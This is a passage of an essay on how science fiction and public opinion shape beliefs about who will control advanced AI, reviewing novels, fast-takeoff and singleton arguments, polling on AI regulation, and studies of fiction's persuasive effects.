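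Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not in the long run, and sees advantages in one, such as the potential to end arms races. But a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its refugees or set it an example, as a bad state does, and surveillance might make it permanent. A singleton could arise if someone gained a decisive technological lead and used it to stop others from catching up. Bostrom notes that people could also create one by prior agreement, a route the stories usually leave out, and that it might share the benefits more fairly than the winner of a technological race would.

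Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Elon Musk admires, are set long after a singularity that went well. Vast AIs called Minds run the ships and habitats where people live without money or private property. In an interview for Roberts's (2014) doctorate, Banks called the Culture "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and said that in any ship the Mind "was what really mattered".

Banks had set out the Culture's politics in a 1994 essay, "A Few Notes on the Culture". Its people vote, and any citizen can call a ballot. Crooked Timber's *Iain Banks has died* (2013) quotes his argument that life in space makes people so dependent on one another that each ship or habitat would become socialist inside, while relations between them stayed loose. In another passage, which appears in A Very Public Sociologist (2013), he looks forward to the day when planning replaces the market, and compares this to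 machine sentience overtaking evolution. Banks therefore had a political programme, in which AI would supply the competence that planners had lacked.

Banks never wrote about the handover, though. When asked how much conflict lay in the Culture's past, he said probably a lot, but "I've never worked it out". Readers learn what rule by kind machines might feel like, but not how anyone could make sure the machines were kind. *Ambiguous Utopia*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, finds hidden cruelties behind the Culture's niceness and an open wish for universal domination. Banks partly conceded this, telling Roberts that the Culture interferes in other societies without permission and that he wanted it to be able to prove, with statistics, that it was right to do so.

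Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) depicts a future with no ruler. The novel follows three generations of one family, beginning in a near future where companies run themselves as software. Later, posthuman minds in the inner solar system take planets apart to build computers and trade in a system called Economics 2.0, which unaltered humans are too slow and simple to take part in. The remaining humans settle around Saturn and still hold elections, but their votes have no effect on the minds closer to the Sun.

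### How politics drops out

The idea that law is too slow to matter draws on several of these authors, and none of them sets it out in full. Put together, the argument is:

1. AI that is good enough at designing AI speeds up its own improvement.
2. The improvement soon becomes so fast that the decisive period lasts only days or months.
3. Whoever leads when that period begins pulls away, and nobody can catch up.
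4. Legislatures and courts need years to act.
5. Nobody can stop the race beforehand, because anyone who holds back hands the lead to someone else.

Ordinary law therefore can't settle who controls advanced AI. The argument depends on the last premise, which comes from Vinge, because a parliament that is too slow to act during the change could still pass laws ten years before it.

The claim that AI can speed up AI research has held up best. It was speculation in 1965, and AI companies now give a growing share of their research to their own models. But AI research also needs chips, electricity and experiments that take weeks to run, and a more intelligent designer can't avoid all of these constraints. Vinge himself described a future in which engineers failed to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, so computers stopped getting faster and runaway improvement never happened.

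Vinge has much less support for the speed of the change. He admits of the days after the event, "I have only analogies to point to". The economist Robin Hanson looked to economic history in *Fund UberTool?*, a 2008 blog post. Firms have always made tools that help improve other tools, and sometimes a group of tools improves together in a loop. Hanson wrote that these bursts "usually run out quickly", and that no more than three in human history were big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. That is a good reason to doubt a change that takes hours. It is a weaker reason to doubt one that takes two or three years, because people did the redesigning in every earlier loop, and an AI that did the work itself might not slow down at the same point.

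Governments can also move faster than the argument assumes. In 2008 the US Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, and in March 2020 many governments closed schools and borders within days. But those governments already had central banks, health laws and trained officials. A state with no AI regulator, no access to the companies' computers and no legal power to halt a training run could do little, even if it moved quickly.

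The first country or company to develop a powerful technology doesn't always come to dominate its rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that lead to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A lead in AI might grow rather than shrink, because AI could help design better AI, while a bomb can't help design the next bomb. But Bostrom's route to a singleton requires the leader to act against its rivals as well as stay ahead of them, and a company could do that only if its own government helped or failed to notice.

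Vinge wrote that trying to stop the race with a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He mentions Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which humanity has outlawed thinking machines, only as an example from fiction. *Open the Future*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), argues that technology is not a law of nature and that people can choose their future, but it also warns that bans push research into secret agencies and global corporations. Something similar happened when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then expanded a secret programme.

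But competition doesn't always prevent people from agreeing on safety rules. In 1975, after pausing some experiments, biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering, and in a 2014 column Kurzweil credited those rules with 39 years free of serious problems. AI is a harder case because far more money and military advantage are at stake.

The last premise is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the leader can't be caught. If any pause would let rivals take the lead, then the lead is small. A small lead is decisive only if the change is extremely fast, so most of the argument depends on speed, the premise with the least evidence.

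The conclusion would be too strong even if every premise were true, because laws on chips, mergers, research funding and military contracts help decide who is ahead when the change begins. Vinge makes this point when he compares the singularity to an avalanche and notes that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions. By this argument, the years before the change are the most important for politics, but stories that open on the night the machine wakes up leave them out.

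### The company as the place where it happens

In singularity stories, the company is often only the setting for the AI's breakthrough, whereas cyberpunk shows what it is like to live for years under companies with their own police, customers and contracts. In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), the founder of a search engine firm builds an AI at a remote estate, and it helps to kill him and escapes. His firm plays little part in the story. In *Her* (2013), a software company sells AI companions, which outgrow their users and leave. The film doesn't show what happens to the company, and its owners' wishes have no effect on the ending.

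The two genres could therefore lead readers to different beliefs. A cyberpunk reader who worries about AI will probably worry about monopoly. Someone raised on singularity stories may think that ownership stops mattering once an AI becomes superintelligent and only its goals count, or that all that matters is who builds it first. *Neuromancer* combines both plots, but its superintelligence leaves the world's companies as they were.

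### What scholars thought in 2020

Scholars of AI have often regarded the singularity plot as a distraction. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics online in the summer of 2020. They asked which stories about AI were most common, how far those stories differed from reality and who told them. Almost all the interviewees thought superintelligence was more fiction than reality. One scientist called human-level AI "more of a question for science fiction" than a realistic expectation.

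The paper gives no count for "almost all", and elsewhere Chubb and colleagues write that the experts disagreed about how likely superintelligence was but agreed that the topic drew attention away from other things. The experts took corporate power much more seriously than superintelligence, and most often mentioned Amazon, Facebook, Google, Apple and Microsoft. One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Another linked the rise of corporations to "the weakening of the state".

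Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that their study records which stories specialists believed were dominant and does not measure the stories themselves or the public's reaction to them. The interviewers also asked directly about dominant stories, which invited people to name the famous ones.

These interviews took place before ChatGPT. By December 2026, AI systems had proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The view that human-level AI belonged to science fiction now looks much less plausible. The interviewees' complaint about distraction doesn't depend on that view, because if superintelligence is close, it matters even more which company builds it and which laws bind that company.

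## Fiction and public beliefs about who will control AI

In 2020, one academic whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed expected a future more like Google than like *The Terminator*. It is hard to say how much of the public would agree. Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI is moving too fast, whether it worries them and whether the government should regulate it, but they have rarely asked who will control it.

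People's beliefs about who will control advanced AI are separate from their beliefs about who should control it, whether anyone can change the outcome, and whom they trust. People can combine these beliefs in almost any way. A voter might expect three companies to control the most powerful AI by 2040, but also think that an elected government should control it, that a law passed in the next few years could still bring that about, and that neither the companies nor the government deserves much trust. Corporate control could become a self-fulfilling prophecy only if many people thought both that companies will win and that nobody can stop them. Polls about trust, or about what the government should do, can't measure how many people hold both beliefs.

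### Who should be in charge

Most Americans want a public or scientific body to decide how AI is developed, but the size of that majority depends heavily on which answers pollsters offer. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from September and October 2025, offers the fullest list. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. It asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, followed by the companies developing the technology. Among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do, the companies came first.

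A Fox News poll offered voters a different list, and the tech industry came first with 28%. State governments had 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while about one in ten voters wanted no regulation. The industry led only because support for public authorities was split among three options, which together had 61%.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether the federal government or state governments should "take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence". The question did not offer companies as an option. Of those surveyed, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and the remaining third weren't sure. In June and July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Republicans were less likely than Democrats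 to say "too little", but 58% of them did.

Questions about human control produce the largest majorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In a poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and in its figures, support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the pollsters described it.

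"Human control" also does not specify which humans are in control. A company whose executives could switch off their AI at any time would count as human control under both questions, even if no court or parliament had any say. Someone frightened by *The Terminator* and someone frightened by *RoboCop* could therefore give the same answer for different reasons.

### Whom people trust

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in "The U.S. government to regulate use of AI effectively" and "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). In total, 67% had little or no confidence in the government, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The figure for companies was 59% (The Next Web, *Half of Americans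 now use AI chatbots*, 2026).

The government question is about competence at regulating and the company question is about responsible behaviour, so the two percentages don't show that Americans trust companies more. When Fox News asked voters more directly which was the bigger threat, they chose Big Tech over big government (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*). Very conservative voters were among the few groups who feared government more.

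Trust can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to fiction. Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats overtook Republicans in doubting that the government could regulate AI. The presidency changed parties during that period, which is a much simpler explanation than a change in the fiction Democrats read.

Trust matters here because it correlates with views on regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favour slowing or banning some kinds of AI development, and people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. A story that led its audience to see every government as bankrupt or corrupt, as in *Snow Crash*, might therefore weaken support for regulation without increasing trust in companies. The survey can't show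 whether this happens, because it found only a correlation at one point in time and didn't measure what people read or watched.

### Whether anyone can change it

Most of the evidence on this belief concerns control over AI in people's own lives. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* reported that a majority of Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* gives the figure as 57% and reports that 61% wanted more control. In Pew Research Center's *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (2025), few AI experts and few members of the general public said they had a great deal or quite a bit of control.

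A person who can't stop an employer from screening job applications with AI may still believe that Congress could ban the practice. Feeling powerless as an individual is different from thinking that the political system is powerless, and the latter matters more for who governs AI.

The Bryson Gillette survey found that 75% of adults thought AI that matches human experts would be developed and 15% thought something would prevent it. For "superhuman" AI, meaning systems far better than the best people at almost every mental task, the figures were 67% and 23%. The "prevent" answers cover both government action and technical obstacles, so the survey doesn't show how many people thought a government could stop the technology if it tried.

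Many people who expected advanced AI still wanted it governed. Nearly three-quarters of all respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The respondents who knew most about current AI were the most likely to expect expert-level AI (86%) and tended to want stronger regulation. This is evidence against the idea that expecting a technology makes people give up on controlling it, although respondents could tell a pollster they supported a pause without sacrificing anything.

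Before asking about superhuman AI, the pollsters described it to respondents and added that many researchers thought the step from expert-level AI might take only months or weeks. Singularity stories describe the same rapid change, but few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Decades of films about runaway machines seem not to have persuaded most people that the change will be sudden.

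### The belief that pollsters rarely measure

None of these American polls asked the public who will control advanced AI. The closest figures come from a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, which asked 350 foreign policy experts to predict the state of the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost 70% expected the leading AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors by then. Three-quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, and only 5% thought that domestic regulators and courts would keep up with AI.

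The experts split on how many organisations could build the most advanced systems, with 46% expecting a few and 54% expecting dozens of states and other actors. They mostly agreed that companies would gain power relative to governments, but not that a handful of megacorporations would own the technology. "Leverage over the state" is also very different from ruling in its place, since banks and oil companies have had leverage for a century without replacing governments.

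Brandt and Segal point to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies joining world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026. An expert who follows such events can conclude from the news alone that companies are gaining power. The main obstacle to showing that fiction influences this belief is that cyberpunk and the news now both encourage it.

The Bryson Gillette survey also asked whether the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and 65% of respondents said it was. A person can think so while considering that outcome unlikely, just as someone can oppose a dam because it might burst. A question that measured beliefs about who will control AI would ask for a forecast, such as "In 2040, who do you think will have the most say over how the most powerful AI systems are used?" Respondents would rate how likely the answer was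 to be companies, national governments, an international body, the AI systems themselves or nobody in particular.

### How a story could change a belief

Media researchers have several explanations of how fiction might influence what people expect, and each of them implies a different test.

In the 1970s, the American communication scholar George Gerbner developed cultivation theory, which proposes that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the real world as resembling the one on screen. Television drama contains far more violence than ordinary life, and he found that heavy viewers overestimated their chance of meeting violence. Later researchers applied the idea to single genres, so a regular viewer of science fiction might absorb its assumptions about technology. If cultivation explains the influence of cyberpunk, the effect should build up over years and be strongest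 in people who watch the most. The average effect is small. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, covering five decades of studies, found a correlation of about 0.1 between viewing and the matching beliefs, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed in 2000 that a person absorbed in a story, a state known as narrative transportation, pictures the events vividly, feels with the characters and has little attention left for objections. A reader who would argue with an essay predicting company rule might not argue with *Snow Crash*, because the novel doesn't argue for that prediction. If Green and Brock are right, one absorbing book could influence a reader's beliefs more than many dull films.

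People can also use fiction as shorthand, as when someone says "like the Matrix" in a conversation about AI. The story then affects which futures come to mind and are easy to discuss, but it might not change which futures people expect.

There is good evidence that stories can persuade. Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis of dozens of experiments found that people exposed to a narrative moved towards its point of view. The average correlations were 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. That is a modest effect, roughly a third of a standard deviation in an experiment with two equal groups. Only five of the studies measured behaviour, so there is much less evidence on whether people then act differently. Much of this research also used stories written or chosen to make a point, often about health, whereas most cyberpunk contains no such clear advice.

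### Killer robots and heavy viewers

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction explained why so many Americans dislike autonomous weapons. Supporters of these weapons had accused people campaigning to ban them of using images from films to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and summarised the results for the political science site Good Authority.

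Young and Carpenter asked everyone in the sample which of a list of popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and so had robots in mind while giving those views. The other half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

Neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on opinion. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so when the film questions came first, but this was true only of the most dedicated fans. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, they talked about moral and tactical problems with letting machines decide whom to kill, and few mentioned science fiction.

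The difference among heavy viewers fits cultivation, but the study doesn't establish it. Young and Carpenter randomised the order of the questions, not how many films people had watched, so fans may differ from other people in ways that also affect their views on weapons. The null results are firmer but have limits too. An experiment with about 500 people in each half would probably miss any shift smaller than nine percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. The study also tested only the effect of a reminder. Nearly everyone in the sample had presumably seen a killer robot on screen long before the survey, so any fear that films had already caused in both halves would not show up as a difference between them.

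These results fit a broader argument by the British media scholar Kitzinger that scientists blame science fiction films for public fears to avoid answering them. Pintér (2026) describes this argument in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on AI and robots in science fiction. Telling people that they got their worries about rule by AI companies from *Blade Runner* would likewise be an easy way to ignore those worries. Pintér concludes from studies published up to 2025 that the genre's effect on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

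### Absorption, viewing and the news

A February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, conducted by the survey firm Qualtrics, measured how often people watched science fiction separately from how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching. Respondents also said how closely they followed science and technology news. They were then questioned about two technologies that exist mainly in stories, uploading a human mind to a computer and terraforming (making another planet habitable). They said whether they supported each one and how likely they thought people were to develop it.

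People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading. But viewing was not directly linked to thinking that mind uploading or terraforming was likely once the researchers controlled for absorption, news use, age, politics and other factors. Absorption was linked to both beliefs. Each one-point increase in absorption went with a rating 0.09 points higher for mind uploading and 0.16 points higher for terraforming, on a likelihood scale from 0 to 3. This pattern is what one would expect if transportation, rather than mere exposure, shapes expectations.

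The survey is still weak evidence that the films cause the belief, because people who already believe in terraforming may find films about it more gripping. The researchers also gave everyone who rarely watched science fiction a score of zero for absorption, so that score partly reflects how often people watch.

Following science news was more strongly linked to expectations than fiction was. For both technologies, each step up the news scale went with an answer 0.29 points higher. If news matters more than fiction for expectations about terraforming, which nobody has done, it probably matters at least as much for expectations about AI companies, which are in the news every day.

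### Do dystopias make people give up?

Caroline Alphin and other critics of cyberpunk worry that readers grow used to corporate power. The best experiments on a related question are in Calvert Jones and Celia Paris's *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). They studied dystopian fiction for young adults, in which powerful elites oppress ordinary people and the heroes rebel. They ran three experiments with 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 college-age people, and in each one they randomly assigned participants to one of three groups.

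In the first experiment, some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film. Others did the same with *Divergent*, another dystopian series, and a control group answered the questions without reading or watching anything. The second experiment replaced *Divergent* with clips from *The Fast and the Furious*, which is violent but not dystopian. The third used news reports and footage of real anti-government protests in Thailand.

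Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how justified various actions were against a government that people saw as unjust. In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris reported increases of seven to eight points in acceptance of violent action. Neither the car chases nor the news from Thailand had this effect. Across the three experiments combined, the average score for armed rebellion was 27 among people who had seen *The Hunger Games* and 20 in the control group. Acceptance of peaceful civil disobedience didn't change.

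These are points on a slider, so they don't mean that 7% more people favoured an uprising. The average participant still thought armed rebellion was mostly unjustified. The effect was weaker in the third experiment, where the fiction and control groups differed by about five points, too little to rule out chance.

The results on resignation are more relevant to corporate rule. If dystopias made people give up, participants should have lost trust in politicians and political efficacy, the sense that they can understand politics and that officials will listen to them. Neither average was lower after the fiction. Average trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 in the control group. Jones and Paris measured efficacy only in the third experiment, where the score for whether officials listen was 57 after the fiction and 53 without it. That difference could easily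 be chance. With fewer than 200 people in the comparison, the experiment rules out a large fall in efficacy but not one of up to about four points.

This is good evidence against the claim that dystopias in general breed apathy, but it doesn't rule out that cyberpunk does. Young people in Jones and Paris's focus groups said that these stories made them feel ordinary people could "challenge the status quo". Katniss Everdeen, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, helps to bring down the regime, while Case in *Neuromancer* takes his money and goes back to hacking. If audiences learn from endings, *Neuromancer* would teach them to accommodate power rather than rebel. The villain in *The Hunger Games* is also a government, and the slider question was about governments, so nobody in these experiments said what they would do about an unjust company.

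Greater acceptance of rebellion might not help public control of AI either, because someone who concludes that only violence can remove a corrupt elite has, in a sense, given up on legislation. Jones and Paris partly measured this by asking how likely participants were to sign petitions, contact their representative, volunteer or comment on politics online. The fiction did not make them significantly more or less likely to do these things.

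### How long the effect lasts

Jones and Paris took all their measurements immediately after the story. A belief that fades within days can do little to change who governs AI. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) tested whether the effects of fiction about climate change last. Reading the stories had small but significant effects on several beliefs and attitudes about global warming. A month later, the effects had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant.

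The effects of fiction on beliefs don't always fade. The psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter reported in 2007 that the influence of false claims in a fictional story grew over two weeks, probably because readers remembered the claims and forgot that they came from fiction. Readers of stories about corporate rule might likewise remember the idea that governments will lose power and forget that it came from a novel. But even a month is short compared with the decades over which people see films about the same kind of company. Later stories might keep renewing a small effect and make it last, which a one-off experiment would not detect.

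### The imagination gap

Fiction may influence what people can picture more than what they think is likely. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

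Students easily described bad futures, such as machine uprisings, dictatorships run by robots and people with nothing left to do, often by referring to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. About a third of them simply named a film and assumed that the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer, with better healthcare, safer streets and robots that do the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. In all 60 interviews, they found only a few explicit references to hopeful science fiction, namely *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*. *Elysium* fits that label poorly, since it is about rich people who live on a space station and leave everyone else on a ruined Earth.

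Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. People also knew the plots of films they had never seen, from jokes and conversation. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

Most of the students, however, thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it heavily. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two thought it highly realistic. Students who considered the dramatic scenarios possible usually put them 100 or 200 years away. A few reacted against the films' gloom and became more optimistic about AI. In the later interviews, many students relied less on films and more on their own use of tools such as ChatGPT, and they talked more about lost jobs and misinformation.

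Vicsek and Pinter do not report corporate rule as a theme. The tyrants in the students' bad futures were machines. One student mentioned *Blade Runner*, but as a first association that she then dismissed, and the paper doesn't connect it with the Tyrell Corporation. The interviews weren't about ownership, so some students may have mentioned companies in passages that Vicsek and Pinter had no reason to quote. Even so, the result suggests that *The Terminator* influences people's imagination much more strongly than cyberpunk does. If people worry about who owns AI, fiction may contribute less to that worry than to the worry about robots.

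Vicsek and Pinter argue that the gap has political consequences because people who can't describe a good future with AI will struggle to debate or demand one, leaving politics only to prevent harms. They suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Their argument is plausible but untested, since the study didn't follow what the students did afterwards, and 60 students in one city can't represent the public.

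Cyberpunk depicts company rule in detail, including its contracts, private police and logos, while hardly any popular film shows a competent public agency supervising a powerful AI. People might want public control but be unable to picture how it would work. Pollsters could test this by asking respondents to describe in a few sentences what a government that successfully controlled AI would do on an ordinary day, and then asking the same about a company.

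### The missing experiment

The researchers in the studies above did not ask people, before or after a story, who they thought would control AI. An experiment could measure this with methods that Jones and Paris have used. Researchers would write one short story, vary only who owns the AI and how the story ends, and randomly assign people to five groups.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
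| Company wins | A company owns a powerful AI and still owns it at the end |
| Company loses | The same story, but a court takes the AI away from the company |
| Ministry wins | The same story, with a government ministry as the owner |
| News | Reports about real AI companies, of the same length |
| Comparison | A story of the same length with no AI or large companies in it |

Comparing the two endings of the company story would show whether the premise or the outcome shapes readers' expectations. If both endings made readers more likely to expect corporate control, the setting would explain the effect, and if only the ending where the company wins did so, the outcome would matter more. The ministry story would show whether any story about concentrated power has the same effect. The news group would show whether fiction adds anything to what people already learn from journalism.

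A week before reading and again right after, participants would divide 100 points among companies, national governments, an international body, the AI itself and nobody, according to how likely each was to control the most powerful AI in 2040. They would then say who should control it, how much a law passed in the next five years could change who will, and how much they trusted AI companies and the government to act responsibly. Asking the same trust question about both would avoid the mismatch in Pew's wording. The researchers would also measure how absorbed participants were in their reading. To see whether beliefs lead to action, they could pay each participant a small bonus and let them give some of it to a group that campaigns for AI legislation.

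They would repeat the questions after one month and after six, because the climate stories had lost their effect within a month. If answers on the 100-point question typically vary by about 25 points from person to person, each group would need roughly 400 people for a good chance of detecting a five-point shift. To allow for a quarter of the participants dropping out, the study would need to start with about 2,700 people. Using several stories for each group would keep the result from depending on a single plot.

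The comparison group would be the weak point, since most people in it would have grown up with films about powerful companies. One story can only add to that, so a null result would not show that decades of cyberpunk had no effect. To cover part of this gap, researchers could put the 100-point question to a few thousand people before Apple's *Neuromancer* series starts in January 2027, ask the same people again in the spring, and check whether viewers' answers had moved further than everyone else's. Because viewers would choose whether to watch, the comparison would be less reliable than one with random assignment, but it would track a real cyberpunk story and its audience.

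## What AI researchers and technology founders take from fiction

Few of the Budapest students who could describe a robot uprising in detail will ever run an AI company. A few thousand researchers, founders and investors, many of whom like to talk about science fiction, have far more say over the technology. A belief that barely shows up in a poll could therefore matter a great deal if ten of the most influential of them hold it.

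Fiction can influence people in several ways. It can shape a career, as when a teenager reads about robots and goes on to study them. It can shape a product, as when engineers copy a fictional device or its look. It can supply shared language, from jokes to the names of rockets. It can also change a political belief, for example by persuading a reader that gifted founders should be free of government.

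Fiction's influence on researchers and founders bears directly on who governs AI only when it changes their political beliefs. The staff of a laboratory could all be Isaac Asimov fans, copy their interface from *Star Trek* and name their meeting rooms after novelists, and still want strict public control. Most of the good evidence is about fiction's effect on careers, products and language, though the public argument is mostly about politics.

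### Twenty researchers in Britain

In the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, the Cambridge literary scholar Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of "sociotechnical futures", meaning the societies that AI research might lead to.

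Fiction had a modest effect on the research itself. One interviewee, who worked on network technology, said that *Neuromancer* influenced his team's work when it came out. Dillon (2022) explains in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* that the novel made the team think about "a cooler interface" but didn't give them their research ideas. Another interviewee, who worked on affective computing (machines that recognise or respond to emotion), credited Agatha Christie with improving her understanding of human behaviour.

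In the clearest case of fiction influencing a career choice, a researcher named Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like his character Susan Calvin. Fiction can also give researchers a shared language. One of the main British AI research centres had named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took the names as a signal that she ought to read both. Dillon thinks shared reading helps a community hold together but may keep other people out, especially if the best-known stories are mostly by white Anglo-American men.

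Interviewees also mentioned *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator*, *Star Wars* and *Robot & Frank*, often as stories they had to deal with when explaining their work to the public. For ethical questions, one drew on Andrei Tarkovsky's films and another on *Madame Bovary*. Science fiction dominated only when they discussed future societies, with examples including Banks's Culture novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy.

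Robinson's trilogy deals with corporate power more fully than any other work on this list. In it, giant companies dominate governments on Earth, and the Martian colonists revolt and write a constitution. Dillon doesn't report whether the interviewee who mentioned it cared about that part of the story. *Neuromancer* is the only cyberpunk novel that an interviewee discusses in her account, and he drew on it for the look of a screen.

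Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call their results preliminary and offer the six areas as categories for others to test. Interviews with twenty people can show that a kind of influence exists but not how common it is. Even a random sample of twenty would have a 12% chance of missing a view that one researcher in ten holds. The interviewees were also describing their own influences, sometimes decades later, and may have credited fiction over duller reasons such as available funding because it makes a better story. The study contains little about politics and did not focus on the people who decide what AI companies do.

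Dillon also writes that claims of direct influence are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people credit his fiction with the idea. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did take an idea from Clarke's fiction, a lift into space, and spent six unsuccessful months trying to make it work with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

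### Selling a device before it exists

Film can help a technology advance even when it didn't inspire the inventor. David Kirby, who studies science in popular culture, coined the term "diegetic prototype" for a device that works in a story before anyone has built it in reality. In *The Future Is Now* (2010), he wrote that such depictions show large audiences a technology's "need, benevolence, and viability".

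Films can create interest in a technology because a script can remove every obstacle. The device never breaks down unless the plot requires it, the characters treat it as normal, and the hero can't succeed without it. Kirby told Cal Poly Magazine that creating interest in a technology means convincing people that it can work, that they need it and that it is safe. A film can do all of this in one scene, long before an engineer could. Kirby told the Walker Art Center that some scientists advise film-makers because they want audiences to wish the technology were real. John Underkoffler designed the gesture-controlled computer in *Minority Report* and later co-founded a company that sold similar systems.

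One of Kirby's examples, the film *Destination Moon* (1950), also suggests that a fictional prototype may build support for a technology without building support for the politics that come with it. In the film, private industrialists pay for the rocket that makes the first Moon landing, and the crew launches early to escape legal attempts to stop the flight. The film may have helped Americans want a Moon rocket, but it did not persuade them to leave the job to industrialists. Nineteen years later, a government agency landed people on the Moon with taxpayers' money.

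Cyberpunk has similarly influenced product design. In 1988 John Walker, of the software company Autodesk, wrote an internal paper proposing a "cyberpunk initiative" to build a doorway into cyberspace within twelve months. The social scientist Ali Rıza Taşkale describes the paper in Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026). This is good evidence that the genre influenced a product, because Walker named it to colleagues only four years after *Neuromancer* was published.

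Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told investors before he unveiled Tesla's Cybertruck in 2019 that it would be "really futuristic, like cyberpunk Blade Runner". Taşkale objects that Musk kept the film's look and dropped its warning. That is a fair criticism of the truck, but its design doesn't show whether Musk admires the film's Tyrell Corporation.

### Did founders mistake warnings for plans?

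In Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, the novelist Charles Stross made the best-known version of the charge that technology billionaires are building what fiction warned against. He wrote that society faces a future it was warned about, "courtesy of dystopian novels mistaken for instruction manuals". He quoted a 2021 joke by the game designer Alex Blechman, in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one.

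The historian Jill Lepore's version of this criticism bears most directly on who governs. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* was published in August 2026. In an interview for Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she described the "Artificial State" as a fantasy, now under construction, in which people no longer consent to their government and corporations own the machines that rule them. She says the people building it read science fiction badly. In a passage quoted in *Tech Bros Stuck in Sci-Fi Childhood*, a post on the literature blog Better Living Through Beowulf, she writes that they take the genre as "a set of assembly instructions". Taşkale (2025) makes much the same argument in *How Silicon Valley Billionaires Use Sci-Fi to Rule*, using the term "science fiction materialized" for billionaires turning speculative stories into real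 policy.

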